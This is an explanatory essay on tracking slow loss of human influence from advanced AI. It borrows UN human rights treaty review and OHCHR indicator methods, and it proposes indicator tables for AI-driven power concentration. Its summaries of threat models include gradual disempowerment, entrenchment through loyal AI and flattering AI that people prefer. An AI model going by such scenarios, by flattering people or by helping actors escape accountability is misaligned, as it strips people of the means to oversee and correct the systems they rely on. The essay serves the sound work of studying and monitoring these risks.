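# Monitoring slow social change from advanced AI through indicators and periodic review

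## Background: periodic reporting on rights, and the worry about slow change from AI

Under the United Nations human rights treaties, expert committees periodically review each government's record and judge its progress towards what it promised. This method suits duties that take years to fulfil. The committees use indicators, such as school enrolment or infant mortality, that they can compare from one review to the next. Some AI researchers now want indicators of social change too. They fear that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgement, without any single event that alerts them. How well periodic review would work here depends on what it would detect, how late, and what people would then do about it.

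### Treaty bodies and progressive realization

The ten UN human rights treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, each of which monitors how states carry out one treaty. The states that have ratified a treaty, called state parties, nominate and elect its experts for renewable four-year terms. The experts serve in their individual capacity and do not represent the governments that elected them, according to the United Nations' *Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. States choose whether to ratify each treaty. The system depends on states accepting the treaties and then putting them into practice, according to an introductory fact sheet by the United Nations (2018).

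Treaty bodies mainly examine reports in which states describe the progress they have made and the problems they have met. The committees can check these reports against other sources. *UN Treaty Bodies*, a guide by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), lists UN agencies, national human rights institutions and civil society groups among these sources. Treaty bodies also rule on individual complaints, conduct inquiries into particular countries, and publish "general comments", which set out how they interpret a treaty.

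The most relevant treaty is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers rights including health, education, food, housing and work. Under article 2(1), each state party commits to taking steps, to the maximum of its available resources, towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of these rights. Lawyers call this progressive realization. It allows for the fact that a government can order its police to stop beating prisoners today but can't provide hospitals, teachers and clean water simply by ordering them. A treaty that required these on the day of ratification would immediately put nearly every poor country in breach.

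Progressive realization leaves governments limited discretion. In *General comment No. 3* (1990), the covenant's treaty body, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, called it a "necessary flexibility device" but read it as a duty to move towards the goal "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". Some duties apply from the start, whatever a state's wealth. A state must not discriminate in granting the rights, and it must begin taking steps soon after the covenant binds it. The committee also thought that lawyers had overstated the contrast with the covenant on civil and political rights, since the two have a good deal in common.

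A duty of this kind concerns the direction and speed of change, and nobody can judge either from a single observation. Suppose that 70 percent of a country's children attend primary school. If the figure five years earlier was 55 percent, the state may well be meeting its duty. If it was 85 percent, the state needs to explain the decline. In a report for the United Nations (2011), the High Commissioner for Human Rights wrote that progressive realization "inevitably requires" states and monitors to follow change over time, and that this need drove the human rights community to devise tools for doing so. Some treaties name specific statistics. The covenant's article on health commits states to reducing infant mortality, and the convention on discrimination against women commits them to reducing the rate at which girls drop out of school. The High Commissioner's framework combines indicators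 of what a state has promised, what it does and what people get. It can also include benchmarks, which are values that an indicator should reach by a stated date.

Regular measurement can miss serious problems if it uses the wrong indicators. Before the uprisings of 2010 and 2011, many development agencies assessed countries in North Africa and the Arab region favourably because they looked at economic growth and steps towards democracy. The High Commissioner's report cites the World Bank's brief on Tunisia as an example. A review based on growth figures alone would have recorded success there until shortly before the government fell. The agencies had taken too little account of growing inequality and of people's unfair exclusion from jobs and social services.

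### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) stated the worry about slow change from AI most fully in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with a sudden takeover by systems that deceive or overpower their makers. Kulveit and colleagues assume neither a sudden takeover nor an abrupt jump in what AI can do.

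The paper begins by observing that large societal systems, such as economies and governments, currently serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line through two kinds of control. They exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. Implicit control comes from these systems' need for people. An army needs soldiers, a treasury needs taxpayers and a firm needs staff, so whoever runs them has to keep those people alive, fairly healthy and at least somewhat willing. The paper argues that implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

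AI reduces the need for people's work. As machines become better and cheaper than people at most kinds of work, including making decisions, managers and officials come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who refuse fall behind. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the sequence in *Gradual disempowerment*. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, and a politician takes on AI advisers and wins elections. These early adopters gain power, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it successfully.

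Both kinds of control then weaken. Implicit control weakens as people are needed less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are well represented. Explicit control can remain in law but lose much of its force. Citizens still vote, but they can no longer back their votes by threatening to withhold their labour, and the state may have acquired far better means of shaping what they believe. AI may also make existing faults worse. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as media that people find hard to stop using, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than human staff did.

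Losses in one domain lead to losses in the others. This is the most important part of the argument because it explains why people might fail to correct course. In a summary that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the authors argue that companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to spend some of that profit on influencing legislators and public opinion. That influence could make it harder to use the state to protect people's economic position, and favourable policy then brings the companies more profit. Eventually, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and the authors think the loss could be effectively irreversible.

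Mowshowitz adds that the scenario does not require AI systems to be misaligned, that is, to have goals at odds with those of the people they serve. It also does not require them to disobey or misunderstand instructions, or to collude. Tests of individual models for deception or disobedience, which make up much of current safety work, could therefore find no problems throughout the scenario.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring about a civilizational catastrophe, says permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Automation alone does not meet this definition, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules or the person in charge. A reviewer can check whether people still have those means, which is a more exact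 test than how much work machines do. For example, a ministry that drafts every letter with AI has lost little if it could stop next month, but it has lost more if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the job, even if its letters are better.

If the argument is right, the process would be hard to monitor for two reasons. First, the early stage looks like success. The first adopters do well and their customers and voters may be pleased, so indicators of prosperity or satisfaction could rise while control weakens. Second, the "gradual" change may be quick. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of five to ten years by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. A committee that met every five years could review a change of that speed only once or twice.

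### The main objection, and the reply

The obvious objection to the worry about slow change from AI is that people will still own the machines, elect the governments and run the courts, and can use those powers to stop AI if it begins to work against them. How well this answers the worry depends on which power is meant, and defenders of the objection have different ones in mind.

 

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a corporate form through which AI agents could hold assets, relies on politics to address this worry. It argues that governments can tax these companies and redistribute the proceeds, and that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". The economist Tyler Cowen relies on competition instead. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he expects AI to be cheap and widely spread, with many human owners and lasting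 checks and balances. He points out that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so, least of all across the border between China and America. He also questions whether humans were ever in control.

The most detailed version comes from the AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappear, he argues, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. AI may come to produce most culture, but people with money will still decide what to consume. Davidson also cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power against their will if their AI systems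 told them the truth, because they would learn what was coming and are few enough to strike a deal. He accepts that most people could lose out, but guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that legal power matters only to the extent that its holders can use it. An owner may find that the only way to stay in business is to let the AI run the firm. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the co-authors answered a commenter who expected shareholders and politicians to step in once something was plainly going wrong. The co-author argued that a chief executive can shut down a department that is doing harm, but this does little to reduce the harm if every competitor is doing the same harm to keep up. The co-author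 also doubted that being "obviously bad" is enough to trigger intervention, since politicians already leave harmful arrangements in place when they have incentives to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that staff get less practice at exercising judgement each time their institution bypasses it, until people keep their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest the machines' decisions.

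Neither side has much evidence, because the situation has not arisen. They disagree largely about coordination. A co-author of the original paper considers it an open question whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together. Cowen's point about collusion mostly doesn't apply, since the argument doesn't require AI systems to collude. Davidson's objections are harder to answer, and the authors have yet to describe in convincing detail how the people at the very top would lose control. Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, using a scenario with about twenty AI companies, rival blocs and a public that prefers flattering AI to truthful AI. He found it more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

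Davidson argues that because the change would be gradual, society can wait, watch the problem emerge and respond with better knowledge than anyone has today. Waiting is reasonable only if somebody is tracking measures that would show the problem while a response is still possible. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics. Mowshowitz, who agrees with nearly everything else in their paper, is unimpressed by this proposal: "if you find an issue then what do you do about it?" Anyone who designs a review also has to plan how to respond to what it finds.

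### Concentration of power, and loss of influence to AI

Much of this disagreement is about who ends up with the power. A review has to distinguish two outcomes. In one, a few people use AI to gain power over everyone else. In the other, people in general, including those who nominally own or command AI systems, lose influence to those systems.

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs offer a workable definition of the first outcome. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration of power, then, is a growing share of that ability in the hands of few actors. They reserve the word "extreme" for cases with three components:

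- **Acquisition.** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power. The group may have better models than anyone else, or more of the chips and data centres that run them, or it may be better placed to exploit AI that everybody has, as a government with a large security service would be.
- **Disempowerment.** The group uses this power to disempower a majority of people severely. It might do so through repression, through control of services that everyone needs, by military force, or by shaping what people know and believe.
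- **Entrenchment.** The new order sustains itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A ruler who has loyal AI systems, for example, no longer depends on the generals and officials who could once have removed him.

The first component, acquisition, is much the easiest to measure. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This is evidence of acquisition, but it does not establish that the three companies have disempowered anyone, let alone that their position is permanent. A review that looked only at market share would therefore raise the alarm too early or for the wrong reason, while waiting for proof of entrenchment would make the report too late for anyone to act on.

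The second outcome can occur without anyone gaining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they relied on to get what they wanted. Control also comes in degrees, and it always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level. For example, a minister may have lost control of a benefits system that the contractor's engineers still control. Asking whether humans have lost control is too vague for a review, so reviewers could instead ask a witness whether a particular office can still change a particular decision and make the change last.

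The two outcomes would be hard to tell apart in their early stages. Both may begin with a falling need for human labour, and Stead and Hobbs list human redundancy among the routes to entrenchment for much the same reason that Kulveit and colleagues give. Davidson describes a mixed case, in which nobody seizes power but market competition still takes it from everyone except a small elite. A fall in wages as a share of national income would be consistent with any of these outcomes. They differ in whether the people at the top can still get their way, and judging that requires other evidence, starting with what happens when those people try to overrule their own systems.

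### Progress towards a goal and decline from an unstated one

The two monitoring tasks differ most in what they measure against. Treaty bodies mostly measure movement towards an agreed goal. States negotiated and ratified the covenant, and although they argue about pace and money, they accept that more children in school and fewer infant deaths count as progress. An AI review would look for movement away from a condition that nobody has specified. No treaty records how much influence citizens, workers or officials ought to have over the systems that govern their lives, or how much they had in 2020. Cowen's question about when humans were ever in control is therefore hard to answer, even for people who reject his conclusion.

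Writers on AI also disagree about which changes would count as progress. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of apparent disempowerment might look like a utopia. Kulveit and colleagues concede that they lack a compelling picture of how people could keep meaningful influence in a society with highly capable AI. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a fall in the share of decisions that humans make is a warning or an improvement. Treaty bodies do not have this problem with infant mortality, because they agree that it should fall.

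The closest concept in human rights practice is retrogression, a step backwards in the protection or enjoyment of a right. *Unwinding Retrogression* recounts that the phrase "deliberately retrogressive measures" appeared in a single sentence of *General comment No. 3*, and that lawyers have since read that sentence as a prohibition on backward steps. A state that takes such a step must justify it under a test the committee has developed. The concept suits AI because it starts from what people already have, so a reviewer can identify a loss without first describing the ideal society. The word "deliberately" fits less well. A committee that finds a retrogressive measure can usually point to a budget cut or a repealed law and ask the government to defend it, but gradual disempowerment could proceed through thousands of separate decisions by firms, agencies and consumers, each defensible and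 none intended to reduce anyone's influence.

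## Turning a broad concern into structural, process and outcome indicators

Reviewers have to decide what to measure before they can find progress or retrogression, and the treaty's wording is little help. Article 12 of the covenant recognizes everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health", but no statistical office publishes a figure for that. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which supports the treaty bodies, has developed a method for turning a phrase like this into a list of things that can be counted. The method is to divide the legal standard into a few attributes and choose structural, process and outcome indicators for each.

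OHCHR uses more than one type of indicator because people's circumstances alone do not show whether a government is doing its duty. *Human Rights Indicators in Global Governance* (Satterthwaite and Rosga, 2008) compares torture with low pay. If officials have tortured someone, the state has almost always violated that person's rights. But if workers cannot live on their wages, a reviewer cannot tell from the wages alone whether the state is violating the covenant by ignoring the problem or complying with it by setting up a minimum wage that has yet to take effect.

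### How the method developed

OHCHR based its definition of an indicator on the work of Paul Hunt, who was the UN's special rapporteur, or independent expert, on the right to health. In a 2003 paper that Rosga and Satterthwaite quote, Hunt wrote that a human rights indicator derives from a specific human rights norm and is used to monitor how far that norm is realized, usually to hold the responsible party to account. A statistic such as infant mortality therefore becomes a human rights indicator when a reviewer ties it to article 12 and asks the government to answer for it.

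In 2005 the chairs of the UN human rights treaty bodies asked for help with the statistics in states' reports. The treaty bodies had made limited use of numbers, and OHCHR thought general social statistics often had only an indirect and unclear connection with legal duties. OHCHR's *Report on Indicators for Monitoring Compliance with International Human Rights Instruments* (2006) set out the method and applied it to four rights: life, judicial review of detention, food and health. *Report on Indicators for Promoting and Monitoring the Implementation of Human Rights* (2008) extended the tables of indicators to twelve rights. According to the United Nations, the treaty bodies endorsed the method in June 2008. OHCHR's *Human Rights Indicators* (2012) is a manual on the method for governments, statisticians and campaigners.

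Between the first two papers, OHCHR tried the method in workshops in countries including Uganda, Guatemala and India. Officials, statisticians and campaigners divided a right into attributes and picked indicators for it, and saw OHCHR's own table only at the end. OHCHR reported a "striking consistency" between their choices and its own. This is good evidence that people can learn the method and reach similar results with it, but weaker evidence that the indicators track the rights, because the organizers had already shown the participants what kinds of indicator to look for.

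### Reading the standard and dividing it into attributes

For the right to health, OHCHR read article 12 together with the committee's general comment on health and the relevant provisions of other treaties, including those on women, children, migrant workers and people with disabilities. Because such texts are general and overlap, OHCHR reduces them to attributes, about four for most rights.

The 2012 guide has three rules for choosing them. The attributes should rest on an exhaustive reading of the standard, so that no part of it drops out. They should be few in number and together reflect the essence of the right. They should also not overlap, since otherwise one failing could count twice. OHCHR qualifies each rule with "to the extent feasible". The right to health has five attributes:

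- sexual and reproductive health
- child mortality and health care
- the natural and occupational environment
- prevention, treatment and control of diseases
- access to health facilities and essential medicines.

OHCHR decided against two other ways of organizing indicators. One used the same headings for every right, such as availability, accessibility and quality. These suit hospitals and housing better than the right to a fair trial, and "adequate" means something different for food than for shelter. The other sorted indicators by three legal duties: to respect a right by not interfering with it, to protect it from interference by others, and to fulfil it by providing what people need. Ordinary statistics often reflect more than one of these duties. A high death rate, for example, could result from a failure in any of them.

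### The three types of indicator, and a worked example

Structural indicators record a state's commitments, including the treaties it has ratified and the laws, policies and institutions it has put in place. Process indicators measure what the state does to carry out those commitments. Outcome indicators measure the results for people. The table below shows the 2008 OHCHR indicators for one attribute of the right to health, child mortality and health care, alongside those that apply to the right as a whole.

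| Type | For the whole right to health | For child mortality and health care |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Relevant treaties ratified; date and coverage of the right in the constitution; date and coverage of laws implementing it; active non-governmental organizations per 100,000 people; estimated share of births, deaths and marriages registered | Time frame and coverage of the national policy on child health and nutrition |
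| Process | Share of complaints investigated and decided, and share to which the government responded effectively; development aid for health, relative to public health spending or national income | Share of schoolchildren taught about health and nutrition; share of children in a programme of regular check-ups; share of infants exclusively breastfed for six months; share of children in public nutrition programmes; share immunized against diseases such as measles |
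| Outcome | None common to all five attributes | Infant and under-five mortality rates; share of children under five who are underweight |

The indicators in the last column form a chain. OHCHR chose the share of schoolchildren taught about health and nutrition because it connects the national policy with the share of underweight children. If the policy works as intended, more children learn about nutrition and fewer are underweight. The registration of births and deaths matters because without it a country has to estimate its infant mortality from surveys.

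A process indicator should also show the state's own effort, and OHCHR reworded several for this reason. The 2006 health table included the share of the population with access to improved sanitation, which can be high because an earlier generation built the sewers, even if the present government has done nothing. The 2008 table instead uses the share of a target group to which access was extended. OHCHR also replaced the number of complaints about the right to health, which can rise because abuses are increasing or because people have begun to trust the complaints office. The newer indicator measures how the authorities dealt with the complaints.

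Whether an indicator measures process or outcome depends on the right under review. Health insurance coverage, for example, is a process indicator for the right to health but an outcome indicator for the right to social security. OHCHR wrote in 2006 that the label may not matter so long as the indicator captures something relevant, but it insisted on at least one outcome indicator for each attribute of a right.

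### Reading the gaps between the types

A reviewer learns most from such a table when the three types of indicator show different results. Suppose a country has an up-to-date policy on child health but few children receive check-ups or vaccines. The state has not provided the staff or clinics to carry out its policy. The committee should then ask about budgets and recruitment, since another law would change little.

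OHCHR warns that higher public spending does not reliably produce better results, and that one region may spend less per person than another in the same country and still do better. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a larger vaccination budget without knowing how many children were vaccinated. For this reason, OHCHR prefers process indicators that measure what a programme delivers over those that measure spending.

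If vaccination has also increased but child mortality has not fallen, the programme may have missed the groups in which most of the deaths occur. A breakdown by region or ethnicity could reveal this. Children may also be dying from causes that vaccines do not prevent, such as dirty water, and the table's other attributes include indicators for such causes. Or it may be too soon to see an effect.

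Child mortality may also fall in a country with no policy to reduce it and little public effort, perhaps because of economic growth or foreign aid. A committee that looked only at outcomes would credit the government, even though the government did little to cause the improvement and it may not last if the aid stops.

None of these gaps proves a violation by itself. The United Nations gives the example of high maternal mortality. To show that it results from discrimination against women, a reviewer has to establish that the deaths are preventable and related to a failure to provide and prioritize care, that no single cause of death among men is comparable in scale, and that the state has a legal duty to meet women's needs in pregnancy and childbirth. Apparent improvements also need checking, because the ratio of girls to boys in primary school, for example, can rise either because more girls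 enrol or because boys drop out.

### Which indicators move first

According to OHCHR's 2006 paper, process indicators are "more sensitive to changes" than outcome indicators, which often move slowly. An outcome such as life expectancy combines the effects of vaccination, education, nutrition and other factors over many years, so a change in any one of them takes time to show. In 2008 OHCHR compared process indicators to flows, such as the number of people who enter detention during a year, and outcome indicators to stocks, such as the number in detention on the last day of the year.

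Some indicators reveal a change years later than others. Suppose a country vaccinates 90 percent of the children born each year, then closes clinics and vaccinates only 60 percent. Annual coverage shows the whole drop in the first year. If the age groups are equal in size and nobody catches up later, the vaccinated share of all children under five falls only to 84 percent that year, because four of the five age groups received their vaccines before the closures. This share takes five years to reach 60 percent. Deaths may not rise until a measles outbreak, and may then rise steeply. A reviewer who responds only to a fall of ten points would respond after one year when using annual coverage and after two when using the share of under-fives. A reviewer who waits for deaths to rise might respond much later.

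Early detection therefore has to rely mainly on process indicators, especially where the final outcome would be hard to reverse. This increases the risk of error, because a process indicator gives useful warning only if what it measures affects the outcome. Strong medical evidence shows that vaccination prevents deaths, so a fall in coverage is alarming in itself. The link between health lessons at school and children's weight is much weaker, and a fall in the number of lessons might have no effect. OHCHR wants process and outcome indicators to be linked by cause and effect, but it acknowledges that one outcome often has several causes. For AI, designers would have to argue for most of these links without evidence from past cases.

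Process indicators can also miss a decline whose cause nobody thought to include. If war or a rise in food prices is killing children, vaccination coverage may remain high while mortality climbs. Reviewers need outcome indicators to detect such declines, even if they do so late. OHCHR supports its claim about speed with reasoning and examples, but not with historical data on how much warning process indicators have given in practice. The claim is a sensible expectation that a designer should test for each indicator.

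### Choosing among the candidates

Many possible indicators fit under each attribute. OHCHR's first test is whether an indicator serves the purpose of the review. Its other criteria, with a short explanation of each, are:

- **Valid and reliable.** The indicator measures what it is supposed to measure, and gives the same result when different people apply it to the same facts.
- **Simple, timely and few.** Reviewers can understand the figures, receive them soon enough to use them, and keep track of them all.
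- **Objective.** The information concerns things that people can in principle observe or verify, such as a child's weight, and comes from an impartial source with sound methods.
- **Comparable.** The figures follow international statistical standards and allow comparison over time and between places.
- **Open to breakdown by group.** Reviewers can separate the figures by sex, age and membership of vulnerable or marginalized groups.

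The 2006 paper also suggests considering what else a statistical office could do with the money that an indicator costs.

These criteria conflict in practice. The 2008 table for the right to health alone has about fifty indicators, which is hard to reconcile with "few". In its 2012 guide, OHCHR says users should choose from the full set according to their purpose and country. Malaria deaths, for example, are informative in parts of Africa and South Asia but not in Scandinavia. This approach is sensible, but it gives a government some room to choose the indicators on which it does well.

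Breaking indicators down by group causes the most difficulty. A national vaccination rate of 90 percent can hide a rate of 50 percent in a small minority, and such differences are a main concern of human rights reviews. But each breakdown multiplies the number of figures. Sex and age are fairly easy to record. Ethnicity is harder to record because it depends partly on how people describe themselves, which can change. Some groups want to appear in the statistics, but identifying a group can be politically sensitive, and collecting the data raises privacy questions.

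OHCHR considered surveys of people's perceptions and expert judgements less useful for assessing compliance, because their results can lack objectivity and consistency over time. This preference for objective facts produces steadier figures, but it makes it harder to monitor concerns that are mainly about how people experience an institution.

### The case against governing by indicators

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry spent six years studying how experts create global indicators, largely by attending their meetings and talking to them. In *The Seductions of Quantification*, she argues that numbers look objective even though the people who produce them decide what to count, how to define it and what to leave out. Countries count what they care about. For example, the United States census records race but not religion, while Denmark does not count race.

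Merry's most practical criticism concerns what she calls "data inertia". Collecting new data is expensive, so the makers of indicators tend to use existing figures, which then determine what the indicators can measure. She contrasts two attempts to assess how the law treats battered women. In New York, fourteen survivors of domestic violence interviewed 75 others about the family courts. The women described losing custody of their children to the men who had beaten them, poor safety in court buildings, and unprofessional judges and lawyers. OHCHR's indicators on violence against women included the share of investigations of law enforcement officials that led to discipline or prosecution, and the share of new police, health and social work recruits who had completed training on the subject. A court system could do well on both while every problem the women described continued. Merry accepts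 that OHCHR's indicators were better for comparing countries and showing the size of the problem worldwide.

A second kind of inertia affects who gets to choose the indicators. At a 2009 meeting in Geneva on measuring violence against women, about twenty participants discussed possible surveys. Representatives of Italy, Canada and the United States could describe how surveys had worked in their countries, but people from poorer countries that had never run one could not speak with the same authority. The experienced countries' methods then became the models for everyone else. Merry found that indicators often take two or three decades to become established, and that by then critics can usually do little more than add a variable.

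This moves authority away from the people who conduct a review. In Merry's account, an indicator's designers make judgements that the reviewers would otherwise have made. *Measuring the World* (Merry, 2011) argues that statistics tend to replace political debate with technical expertise. OHCHR, for example, divides the right to health into five attributes. Article 12 covers physical and mental health, but none of the five is mental health. Suicide rates and the inspection of mental health facilities appear among the indicators on disease. Another panel could have given mental health its own attribute, and committees using that panel's table would then have asked governments more about it.

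Rosga and Satterthwaite connect human rights indicators with the spread of auditing from finance into many other kinds of organization. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights first tried to create and apply indicators itself. It later asked states to choose their own and took on reviewing them. Rosga and Satterthwaite call this "monitoring of monitoring" and think it partly replaces the assessment of people's rights with an audit of the state's record-keeping. A government could then impress a committee with its excellent statistical system without improving people's lives.

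Rosga and Satterthwaite (2012), in *Measuring Human Rights*, do not think that abolishing indicators would settle who is responsible for judging a state's performance. International law has never made this clear, and a committee that used only words would face the same uncertainty. Numbers make the uncertainty harder to see, because a dispute about authority starts to look like a shortage of data. Rosga and Satterthwaite began as sceptics but came to see an advantage in using numbers as well. Arguments about which numbers to use can lead to debate about political questions, and campaigners can use the language of science to hold governments to account, which may help the public put pressure on them.

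### The defenders' reply

OHCHR concedes much of this in its 2012 guide. Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner, wrote in the foreword that devising an indicator is not a "value-neutral exercise". OHCHR also says that indicators can aid qualitative and judicial assessment but not replace it, and that they are unsuitable for ranking states. Its position on ranking answers part of Merry's criticism, since she is particularly concerned with composite scores that merge many figures into one rank. OHCHR's tables keep the figures separate, and each attribute comes from identified treaty provisions, so anyone who thinks that mental health deserves more attention can cite the treaty text to argue for it.

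People affected by a problem can help develop the indicators themselves, without relying on international experts. The United Nations describes how residents of the Seven Towers, a group of apartment blocks in Northern Ireland, worked with civil society organizations to develop six indicators of their housing conditions. The residents collected the data, and the responsible minister committed to improvements that they then monitored. The project resembled the one in New York, except that it produced figures residents could follow over time.

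OHCHR's reply to data inertia is less convincing. It argues that offices can often rework existing statistics to bring out their human rights aspects, and that missing breakdowns only delay an indicator's use until the data arrive. Yet its 2008 report states an intention to "explore and exhaust" commonly available information, which is close to what Merry describes. This does limited harm for child mortality, because health ministries already count most of what matters. It does more harm for a new concern on which nobody has collected figures. A designer facing such a concern should first ask the people affected what has gone wrong, as the New York group did, and then look at the available data.

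### How far committees have used the framework

Treaty bodies have adopted the framework more fully when requesting information from states than when tracking states over time. According to the United Nations, by 2011 the reporting guidelines of every treaty body asked for statistics broken down by group. The guidelines of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also asked states to develop indicators with OHCHR's framework and tables in mind.

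Committees also cite figures in their concluding observations, the written findings that follow a review. The Committee on the Rights of the Child compared effort with results when it noted that Mozambique spent least in provinces where indicators of children's well-being were among the worst. The committee on discrimination against women commended Laos after women's share of seats in its National Assembly rose from 9.4 percent in the 1992–1997 legislature to 22.9 percent in the 2002–2007 legislature.

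Comparisons over time like the one for Laos were not routine. The 2011 report found that treaty bodies had "not yet established a consistent practice" of using indicators across several reporting periods to check whether states had followed their recommendations. It attributed this partly to limited resources and partly to changes in how states collect data, which can make old and new figures impossible to compare. A year later, Pillay wrote in OHCHR's guide that the use of indicators for human rights had "not yet become systematic". Both assessments are more than a decade old. They describe a system that had good tables and regular reports but seldom followed the same figures from one review to the next, which reviewers need to do to notice a slow decline.

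## Choosing indicators for concentration of power

OHCHR's method starts from a treaty article, but no treaty has an article on the concentration of power, so a designer has to start from a definition and ask what would let an actor get its way despite other people's resistance once AI is widely used. OHCHR's rules for choosing attributes still apply.

### Four attributes and their indicators

Stead and Hobbs describe forms of disempowerment that suggest four attributes. An actor may control the computing capacity and models that others need, take a large share of income and assets, shape what people know, or command the state's force and administration. The table below proposes one indicator of each type for each attribute and shows whether data exist.

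| Attribute | Structural | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and models | Date and coverage of competition rules for AI chips, cloud computing and models (data exist) | Share of large AI supply deals and investments that a competition authority examined (proposed) | Share of AI computing capacity that the five largest firms own (data exist) |
| Income and ownership | Date and coverage of laws that make companies name their ultimate owners (data exist) | Tax that the largest AI companies pay, as a share of their profits (partial data) | Labour's share of national income (data exist) |
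| Information | Date and coverage of outside auditors' right to inspect large AI assistants and news feeds (data exist) | Share of the largest assistants and feeds that auditors inspected that year (proposed) | Share of people who get most of their news through the three largest AI systems (proposed) |
| State force and administration | Date and coverage of laws that require the legislature to approve AI for police, military and welfare use (data exist) | Share of government AI contracts, by value, that an independent auditor examined (proposed) | Number of officials whose cooperation a government needs to run a large police operation or stop a group's benefits (proposed) |

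Laws are public, so anyone can compile the structural column, though it may take a lawyer to judge whether an old law covers a new product. Only two of the outcome indicators have regular figures, and both are economic, which is another example of Merry's data inertia. Chip companies report their sales to investors every quarter, but police forces have no reason to publish how many officers they could do without. Reviewers who started from the available figures would therefore follow the chip market closely but learn almost nothing about coercion.

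When a human rights review covers the right to health, the state owes the duty, so its efforts count in its favour. In the last row, the state may be the one gaining power, and more spending on AI administration could be part of the problem. That row's process indicator therefore measures the work of someone independent of the government.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues for a 2025 conference on AI ethics, proposes a more ambitious design. It takes its definition of power from the political scientists Robert Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner, who describe a relation among human actors in which the wishes of some affect what others do, or are inclined to do, in the direction the first group wants. A company therefore has no total amount of power, only power over particular ministries, universities or groups of users, and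 it may have much more over some than over others.

The index would describe the power of any actor A over any actor B along four main dimensions:

- **Bases.** These are the resources that A can draw on, such as data, money or computing capacity. They do nothing until A uses them.
- **Means.** These are the ways in which A uses its resources to affect B. A government, for example, can pass a law that forces a company to act.
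- **Scope.** This covers the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect. A social media company may affect a user's political beliefs and emotions.
- **Degree.** This is how far A can change the probability that B will act in a particular way.

In the case of a technology company's power over a university, the bases are the company's money and models, and the means include research grants, access to the models and job offers to staff. The scope includes the topics the university studies. To find the degree of power, a reviewer would have to estimate how much more likely a department is to study a topic because the company pays for it.

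Kim and colleagues also include the costs to both sides. Their text describes B's cost as the cost of complying, but their diagram shows the cost of refusing. A reviewer should prefer the cost of refusing, because it measures dependence. A university that would lose access to every leading model if it displeased one company depends on that company, even if the cost of complying is low.

The paper starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society (which includes the general public), the technology sector and government. These form twelve one-way relationships. Each relationship needs six entries, four for dimensions and two for costs, so the index needs 72 in total. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version might divide the technology sector into ten actors. That would make thirteen actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries, few of which anyone now measures. But a review of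 concentration needs some such division, because if one company absorbed all the others, the technology sector's power over government might look much the same as before.

Panels of experts would settle the details through the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The organizers would recruit people from industry, academia, government and civil society, partly through their own contacts, and then look for people they had missed. The first round would test the general idea, and later rounds would cover which actors, indicators and data sources to use, who should publish the results, and how often. After each round, participants would see a summary showing the level of support for each idea, and the rounds would continue until answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because some participants will have power over others, and a campaigner may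 otherwise defer to a well-known professor or a company's chief scientist.

Kim and colleagues define the concept but do not measure it. They carry out the first of ten steps in a handbook on composite indices by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Later steps include choosing data, setting weights and testing how much the results depend on those weights. Their early judgement is that the largest disparities in power are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power. But they infer this from cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the spread of capable models. These are changes in the bases of power, and the paper itself lists reducing power to resources as a common mistake in measuring it.

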